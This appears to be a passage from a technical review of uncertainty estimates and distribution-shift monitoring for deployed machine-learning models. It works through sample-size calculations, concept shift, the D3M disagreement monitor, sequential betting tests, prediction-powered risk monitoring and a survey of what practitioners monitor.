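Chemists also use spread in active learning, to choose the next materials to measure or simulate. A common rule is to pick those with the largest spread. *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be* (Dale, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule on materials containing an element missing from the training data.

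The effect of leaving out an element depended on which one it was. For formation energy, a measure of a compound's stability, the average error of a single network was as follows, in electronvolts per atom:

| Element left out | Error on familiar compounds | Error on compounds with that element |
|---|---|---|
| Iron | 0.037 | 0.064 |
| Fluorine | 0.036 | 1.091 |

If the spread matches the size of the errors on familiar compounds, it would have to grow thirtyfold to match them on fluorine compounds, but less than twofold on iron compounds. An engineer can't tell from the familiar data which of these situations applies.

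Dale and colleagues used only familiar compounds to fit two corrections to the spread, a simple rescaling and a small neural network that reshaped the whole distribution of spreads. In the fluorine test, the neural network made calibration on familiar compounds almost perfect, but the rescaling worked slightly better on fluorine compounds. Across all the tests, a correction that improved calibration on familiar data sometimes made it worse on unfamiliar data. Good calibration on held-out familiar data can therefore give false confidence in the error bars for a new kind of material.

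Choosing the materials with the largest spread generally worked no better than choosing at random. For fluorine compounds, random choice was as good or better until the researchers had added about a fifth of the available compounds. For iron compounds, choosing by ensemble spread was consistently better, but the difference was within the variation between repeated runs. Models based on decision trees gave similar results.

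The paper's results partly contradict the suggestion in its title that bad calibration may be to blame. Simple rescaling hardly changes the order of the materials, so selecting by the rescaled spread gave much the same compounds as selecting by the original. A wrong scale alone therefore cannot explain why the rule failed. Either the ranking was poor, or the most uncertain compounds were not the most useful to learn from. They might, for example, have been so similar that the model learned little from them after the first few.

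The formation energies and the electronic properties in a second set of tests came from quantum-mechanical calculations, which can be systematically wrong but do not scatter as repeated measurements do. A third dataset contained measured solubilities of 1,128 compounds, which probably include experimental noise. Its results deserve little weight because the reported error was higher on the training compounds (1.77) than on familiar test compounds (0.06), the reverse of what one would expect. Dale and colleagues did not vary the noise in any of the three datasets.

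## Monitoring deployed systems for change

An alarm that checks pictures one at a time misses most mildly corrupted ones, but averaging over many pictures can reveal a much smaller rise in spread. Suppose an uncertainty score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary inputs, and a change in the population raises the mean to 0.2. The average of 214 independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.068, so the rise is about three standard deviations of the average.

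A one-sided test with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent has a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise of δ in the mean if the number of inputs is at least

n = ( (1.645 + 1.282) σ / δ )²

where σ is the standard deviation of the score. The 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate, and the 1.282 sets the chance of detection. The last column of the table assumes a clinic that makes 20 scans a day.

| Standard deviation of the score | Share of inputs that changed | Rise in the mean | Inputs needed | Time at 20 a day |
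|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 0.2 | 214 | 11 days |
| 2 | all | 0.2 | 857 | 6 weeks |
| 1 | a tenth | 0.02 | 21,400 | 3 years |

Doubling the standard deviation of the scores quadruples the number of inputs a test needs to detect a given rise in the mean score. Noisy training labels can therefore slow down a monitor, because they can widen the distribution of scores on ordinary inputs. If only a tenth of the inputs have changed, the mean rises by a tenth as much as it would if all of them had, and the test needs a hundred times as many inputs.

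The formula assumes that the scores are independent. If the clinic takes ten images of each patient and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, from 214 to about 1,180 images. The formula also assumes that the ordinary mean is known. An engineer who estimates that mean from a held-out sample of the same size needs twice as many new inputs.

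A baseline that varies causes more trouble. Suppose the daily mean varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 for harmless reasons, such as different patients on different weekdays. A test that ignores this would raise a false alarm on 18 percent of days with 214 inputs a day, and on 43 percent with 10,000. The false alarm rate rises with more data because the test becomes sensitive enough to detect the harmless variation. The engineer has to measure how much the daily means vary and set the threshold accordingly.

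### Changes that no sample size reveals

A test on the mean cannot detect a shift that leaves the mean unchanged. If entropy rises by 0.2 on half the inputs and falls by 0.2 on the other half, the mean stays the same however many inputs arrive. Comparing the whole distribution of scores with the old one can reveal this change. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for instance, measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

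Concept shift with unchanged inputs is harder to detect. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a classifier has learned the correct rule exactly. After deployment, the input distribution stays the same, but each label is wrong with probability β, regardless of the input. The classifier's accuracy falls from 100 percent to 1 − β everywhere. With β = 0.2, one prediction in five no longer matches its label, but any monitor that uses only inputs and predictions will raise an alarm exactly as often as before.

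A few labels are enough to detect the change here. There were no mismatches before it, and checking eleven predictions afterward would have a 91 percent chance of finding at least one.

Such a mismatch can arise because the world has become less predictable, in which case the model is less reliable, or because the people who supply the labels have become careless. In the second case, the model's answers are as good as ever, and an alarm based on those labels is false. Someone has to examine the labels to tell which has happened.

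In another of their examples, the change affects only part of the inputs. There are five classes, and at first the correct class depends only on the first feature. After deployment, the labels become random wherever the second feature is below 0.1, which is a tenth of the inputs. Accuracy drops to 20 percent there and stays at 100 percent elsewhere, so overall accuracy is 92 percent. The classifier never uses the second feature, so the spread of its predictions cannot show where the errors are.

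### From any change to harmful change

Early monitors tested whether the data had changed at all. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of inputs could plausibly come from the same distribution. This is difficult with raw images, which have thousands of pixel values, so engineers first reduce each image to a few numbers. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of doing this on several datasets, with shifts of different kinds and strengths. Two-sample tests that used an already trained classifier for the reduction worked best. Training a model to tell old data from new also helped to describe a shift and judge whether it was harmful.

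Many changes are harmless, though, and a sensitive test will report them too. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed a monitor called D3M to ignore shifts that do not reduce accuracy. It needs neither new labels nor, after deployment, the training data, which privacy rules may prevent a hospital from keeping. It works as follows:

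1. Train a network whose last layer gives a distribution over logits for each input instead of a single set of logits. The model's answer is the class with the highest average probability.
2. Take a batch of ordinary held-out inputs. For each input, draw one set of logits, convert it into class probabilities and draw a label from them. Record the share of the batch in which the drawn label differs from the model's answer. Repeat the draws many times and keep the highest share.
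3. Do the same for many other ordinary batches to learn how high this maximum usually gets.
4. After deployment, compute the maximum for a batch of new inputs. Raise an alarm if it is higher than, say, 90 percent of the ordinary values.

The quantity that Nguyen and colleagues call disagreement behaves more like total uncertainty. Even if every plausible model gives a picture probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so that their mutual information is zero, a label drawn from those probabilities differs from the model's answer 40 percent of the time. Apart from a temperature adjustment, the expected share of labels that differ from the model's answers is one minus the highest class probability, averaged over the batch. Nguyen and colleagues added this random draw because the sampled logits alone mostly gave the same answer as the model.

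Noisy training labels would therefore raise D3M's baseline. In batches of 50, a share that averages 5 percent varies by about 3 percentage points from batch to batch, and one that averages 40 percent varies by about 7. The main D3M experiments did not vary label noise, so they do not show how much it would weaken detection.

### What the proofs about D3M cover

The theory concerns an idealised version of D3M for two classes. This version searches all models that are about as accurate as the deployed one on ordinary data for the one that disagrees with it most. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the relation between input and label stays the same, which rules out concept shift. If the true rule is among the models searched, every shift that raises the deployed model's error also raises its disagreement with at least one of them, the true rule.

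The argument for the converse, that a rise in disagreement means a rise in error, fails. It requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is the most by which the shift can change the probability of any event and ε is the deployed model's error on ordinary data. But "the two models disagree" is itself an event, so its probability cannot rise by more than κ, and no actual shift can meet the condition. This failure is unsurprising, because models may start to disagree about unfamiliar inputs while the deployed one is still right. The guarantee against false alarms therefore covers shifts on which no plausible model disagrees more than before, but not every shift that leaves accuracy intact.

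They also prove that the monitor can miss harmful shifts regardless of the number of inputs. Suppose the deployed model has an error of 5 percent and there are two alternatives:

| Alternative model | Disagreement on ordinary inputs | Disagreement on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 8% |
| Second | 10% | 0% |
| Maximum | 10% | 8% |

The first alternative's disagreement has quadrupled, but the maximum has fallen, so no alarm goes off. Two models with errors of at most 5 percent can disagree on at most 10 percent of ordinary inputs. If noisy training labels make the deployed model less accurate, this limit rises, and monitoring is more likely to miss a change in this way.

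### How well disagreement worked in tests

The experiments used three public datasets on which the model's accuracy was known to fall. One contains records of heart patients from different hospitals. CIFAR-10.1 is a new collection of photographs in the CIFAR-10 classes. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, which stain and scan their slides differently. The table shows how often each monitor detected the shift from 10 inputs and from 50, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 10 percent.

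| Monitor | Heart patients | New photographs | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the classifier's outputs | 13% / 46% | 7% / 12% | 16% / 87% |
| Distance between features | 11% / 66% | 5% / 4% | 16% / 89% |
| Deep ensemble | 13% / 64% | 33% / 68% | 14% / 82% |
| Detectron | 24% / 82% | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% |
| D3M | 38% / 69% | 40% / 74% | 89% / 99% |

The new photographs look so much like the old ones that the tests on outputs and feature distances did about as well as raising alarms at random, even with batches of 50 pictures. The ensemble, Detectron and D3M detected the change in most batches of that size. Detectron, an earlier method, was usually the most reliable of the three, but it needs the training data and has to fine-tune a model for each check.

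D3M's results varied a lot between training runs. On the heart data, its detection rate with batches of 50 patients had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten runs. Its average rate even fell from 38 to 25 percent when the batch grew from 10 patients to 20. An engineer who trains the monitor once could get a good one or a nearly useless one, and would need examples of harmful shifts to tell which.

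Nguyen and colleagues also ran a retrospective test on hospital records, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained it on data from before 2018 and applied it to each later half-year. The model's performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms, while some other monitors raised more. To create a harmful shift, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures with a growing share of patients of other ages. Performance fell clearly, and every monitor detected the shift. D3M's advantage in this test was therefore that it raised fewer false alarms than some of the other monitors.

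### Testing after every decision

A team that repeats an ordinary test will eventually get a false alarm. With daily tests and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the chance of at least one false alarm exceeds 50 percent after 14 days. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a test that an engineer can check after every decision without this problem. The test requires the true label after each decision, so it measures errors directly rather than spread.

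The test works like a series of bets that the error rate is too high. Let z be the loss on one decision, for example 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and let ε be the highest acceptable average loss. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each decision by

1 + λ(z − ε)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen from past results only. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 2, an error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a correct decision multiplies it by 0.8. If the error rate is exactly 10 percent, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the wealth has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 10 is then at most 1 in 10. An alarm at a wealth of 10 therefore has at most a 10 percent chance of going off at any time while the error rate is acceptable. If the error rate rises to 30 percent, the wealth typically reaches 10 after about 15 decisions, and at 20 percent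 it takes about 84.

This guarantee needs no assumption about how the data change. Detection takes longer if the shift is small or comes late, because bad results must first outweigh a long record of good ones. Timans and colleagues reduce this delay by using only the most recent decisions, but a short window makes the monitor more sensitive to chance.

One experiment tested predictive spread itself. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 received a stream of CIFAR-10 pictures and house numbers, and flagged a picture as an outlier if the entropy of its prediction exceeded a threshold. Flagging a CIFAR-10 picture or missing a house number counted as an error. The share of house numbers rose by 5 percentage points every 200 pictures. The monitor followed many thresholds at once, removed each one when its error rate appeared to exceed 10 percent, and eventually removed them all.

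A useful alarm can fail in this way when the mix of pictures changes. Suppose a threshold wrongly flags 5 percent of the CIFAR-10 pictures and misses 40 percent of the house numbers. If a share s of the pictures are house numbers, the error rate is 0.05(1 − s) + 0.4s. This exceeds 10 percent once s is above about 14 percent, even though the detector still tells the two kinds of picture apart as well as it did at the start.

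They also ran tests on two natural changes, one in satellite photographs taken over 16 years and one in measurements from a ship's gas turbine as its compressor wore out. In both, the bets had the shortest detection delay among the methods with a guarantee against false alarms. Watching the average of recent errors was faster but raised more false alarms. On the satellite photographs, errors fell slightly in the second year of the test and then rose sharply, so a team that checked only the early results would have been reassured too soon.

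### Adding predicted labels to a few true ones

True labels are often too expensive to collect for every decision. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few of them with labels that another model predicts. At each step in their experiments, the monitor received one input with a true label and 15 without. It estimates the error rate in two parts:

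- It compares the deployed model's answers on the unlabelled inputs with the predicted labels.
- On the labelled inputs, it measures how much the predicted labels understate or overstate the error, and adds this correction.

Suppose the deployed model's true error rate is 20 percent, but the rate measured with predicted labels is only 12 percent because both models make the same mistake on 8 percent of inputs. The correction averages 8 points, so the estimate is right on average. This holds however inaccurate the predicted labels are, though better labels make the estimate more precise. In this example, the variance of the estimate at each step is 0.081, compared with 0.16 for the true label alone.

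The monitor then computes a lower confidence limit for the average error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when this limit exceeds the error rate the engineers consider acceptable. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen value, which was 25 percent in most of the experiments. But averaging over the whole period slows the response. If the error rate doubles from 10 to 20 percent after 1,000 steps, the average takes another 250 steps to reach 12 percent.

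Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images and monitored a network trained on clean ones. They also monitored a small language model as it answered exam and general-knowledge questions that became harder after step 200.

| Task | Limit exceeded at step | Alarm, true labels only | Alarm, true and predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy pictures | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| Harder questions | 280 | 530 | 500 |

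Predicted labels shortened the delay by 20 percent for the pictures and 12 percent for the questions. A monitor that used no true labels never raised an alarm on the pictures. The benefit depended on the model that predicted the labels. With equal weight on predicted and true labels, the average alarm came at step 528 with the weakest model tested and at step 461 with the strongest. When the weight was adjusted to past results, the average alarms came earlier, at steps 509 and 450.

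In another version, the deployed model supplied the predicted labels. Comparing its answers with themselves would always give an error rate of zero, so the researchers used the squared difference between its probabilities and its top answer. With two classes, this is 0.01 if the top answer has a probability of 0.9 and 0.16 if it has 0.6, so it measures predictive spread. Adding it to the true labels brought the alarm forward from about step 790 to step 760. This saving of about 30 labels out of 790 directly estimates what spread adds when true labels are available. The correction from true labels kept the model's overconfidence from misleading the monitor.

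### What fresh labels cost and what they buy

Labelling a small random sample of inputs can reveal changes that spread cannot. With the same false-alarm rate and power as before, detecting a rise in the error rate from 5 to 10 percent takes about 221 labels, and detecting a rise from 5 to 25 percent takes about 21.

These numbers hold only if the new labels are correct. Suppose there are two classes and the people who check the predictions are wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the model. A true error rate of 5 percent then looks like 14 percent, and one of 10 percent looks like 18 percent. The observed rise is 4 points instead of 5, and the chance variation is larger, so the test needs about 707 labels. If the checkers became careless after the engineers measured the baseline, the monitor would report a deterioration that had not happened.

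Labels may also arrive late. For the model that predicts death within 14 days, a surviving patient's label is available only after two weeks. A monitor of predictive spread can react on the first day, so it is worth using even though it will miss some changes.

Labels can also show where a model fails. Zhou and colleagues use a small labelled sample from the new population to train an audit model that predicts whether the old model's answer is correct. Its inputs can include the original features, the old model's entropy, ensemble disagreement and distance from the training data. In their example, where a tenth of the inputs have random labels, entropy and disagreement would not help the audit model, but the second feature shows exactly where the errors are.

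The audit model can also improve conformal prediction, a method that gives a list of possible classes for each input and guarantees that the list contains the right one in, say, 90 percent of cases. In the same example, the old model's single answers are right 92 percent of the time, so they meet this requirement on average, even though they are right for only 20 percent of inputs in the affected region. With 200 to 5,000 new labels, lists based on the audit model contained the right class much more often for such inputs and stayed short for easy ones. Retraining the classifier on the same labels produced lists that were too long, particularly when labels were scarce.

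The approach also worked on tissue images when a tenth of them came from a hospital not in the training data. Its main weakness is that a very small sample may not be enough to train a good audit model, especially since the method must set aside part of the sample to keep its guarantee.

### False alarms and missed changes

Harmful changes are rare, so most alarms can be false even if the test is good. Suppose a team runs the test with 214 inputs once a week, and a harmful change that raises the mean score by 0.2 begins in one week out of 100. The team could set the false-alarm rate at 5 percent or 1 percent:

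| False-alarm rate | Chance of detecting the change that week | False alarms in 100 weeks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 5 | 15% |
| 1% | 73% | 1 | 42% |

The stricter setting avoids four false alarms in 100 weeks but raises the chance of missing the change in its first week by 17 percentage points. It is better only if such a miss does less than about 23 times as much harm as a false alarm. If an alarm means that someone checks a few dozen predictions, the looser setting is probably better. Timans and colleagues mention stopping a production line and refusing loans by default as costly responses, and these favour the stricter setting. The calculation leaves out the possibility that people who receive too many false alarms may begin to ignore them.

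A team can make false alarms less disruptive by treating a rise in spread as a reason to collect labels instead of shutting the system down. The team would still need to label some inputs at regular intervals to catch concept shift.

### What practitioners monitor

Uncertainty plays a small part in published work on monitoring. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 sources, of which 100 were academic papers and 36 were industry documents such as blog posts and white papers. Their tables list the techniques and measures in each source:

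| Technique | Academic papers | Industry sources |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against true labels | 13 | 15 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for changes in the inputs | 11 | 8 |
| Any measure based on uncertainty | 6 | 2 |

Only one of the 136 sources used predictive entropy or mutual information to monitor performance. These counts cover publications rather than systems in use, and a company may monitor things it never writes about. Still, accuracy appears in 15 of the 36 industry sources, so many practitioners evidently expect to get at least some labels.

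Naveed and colleagues found that a shortage of labels made up 8 percent of the reasons for monitoring in industry sources and 3 percent in academic ones. They suggest academic papers often assume labels are available. Only one source set out to prevent alert fatigue, although every monitor that runs for long enough produces false alarms.

The review also cites an earlier survey that found little evidence or practical guidance on how hospitals should monitor the performance of their AI systems. The retrospective hospital test of D3M adds some evidence, but the researchers chose the shifts and already knew the outcomes. A live test would also have to show what staff did after an alarm and whether patients benefited. As a modest first step, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a hospital log the alarms and have a committee review them periodically.
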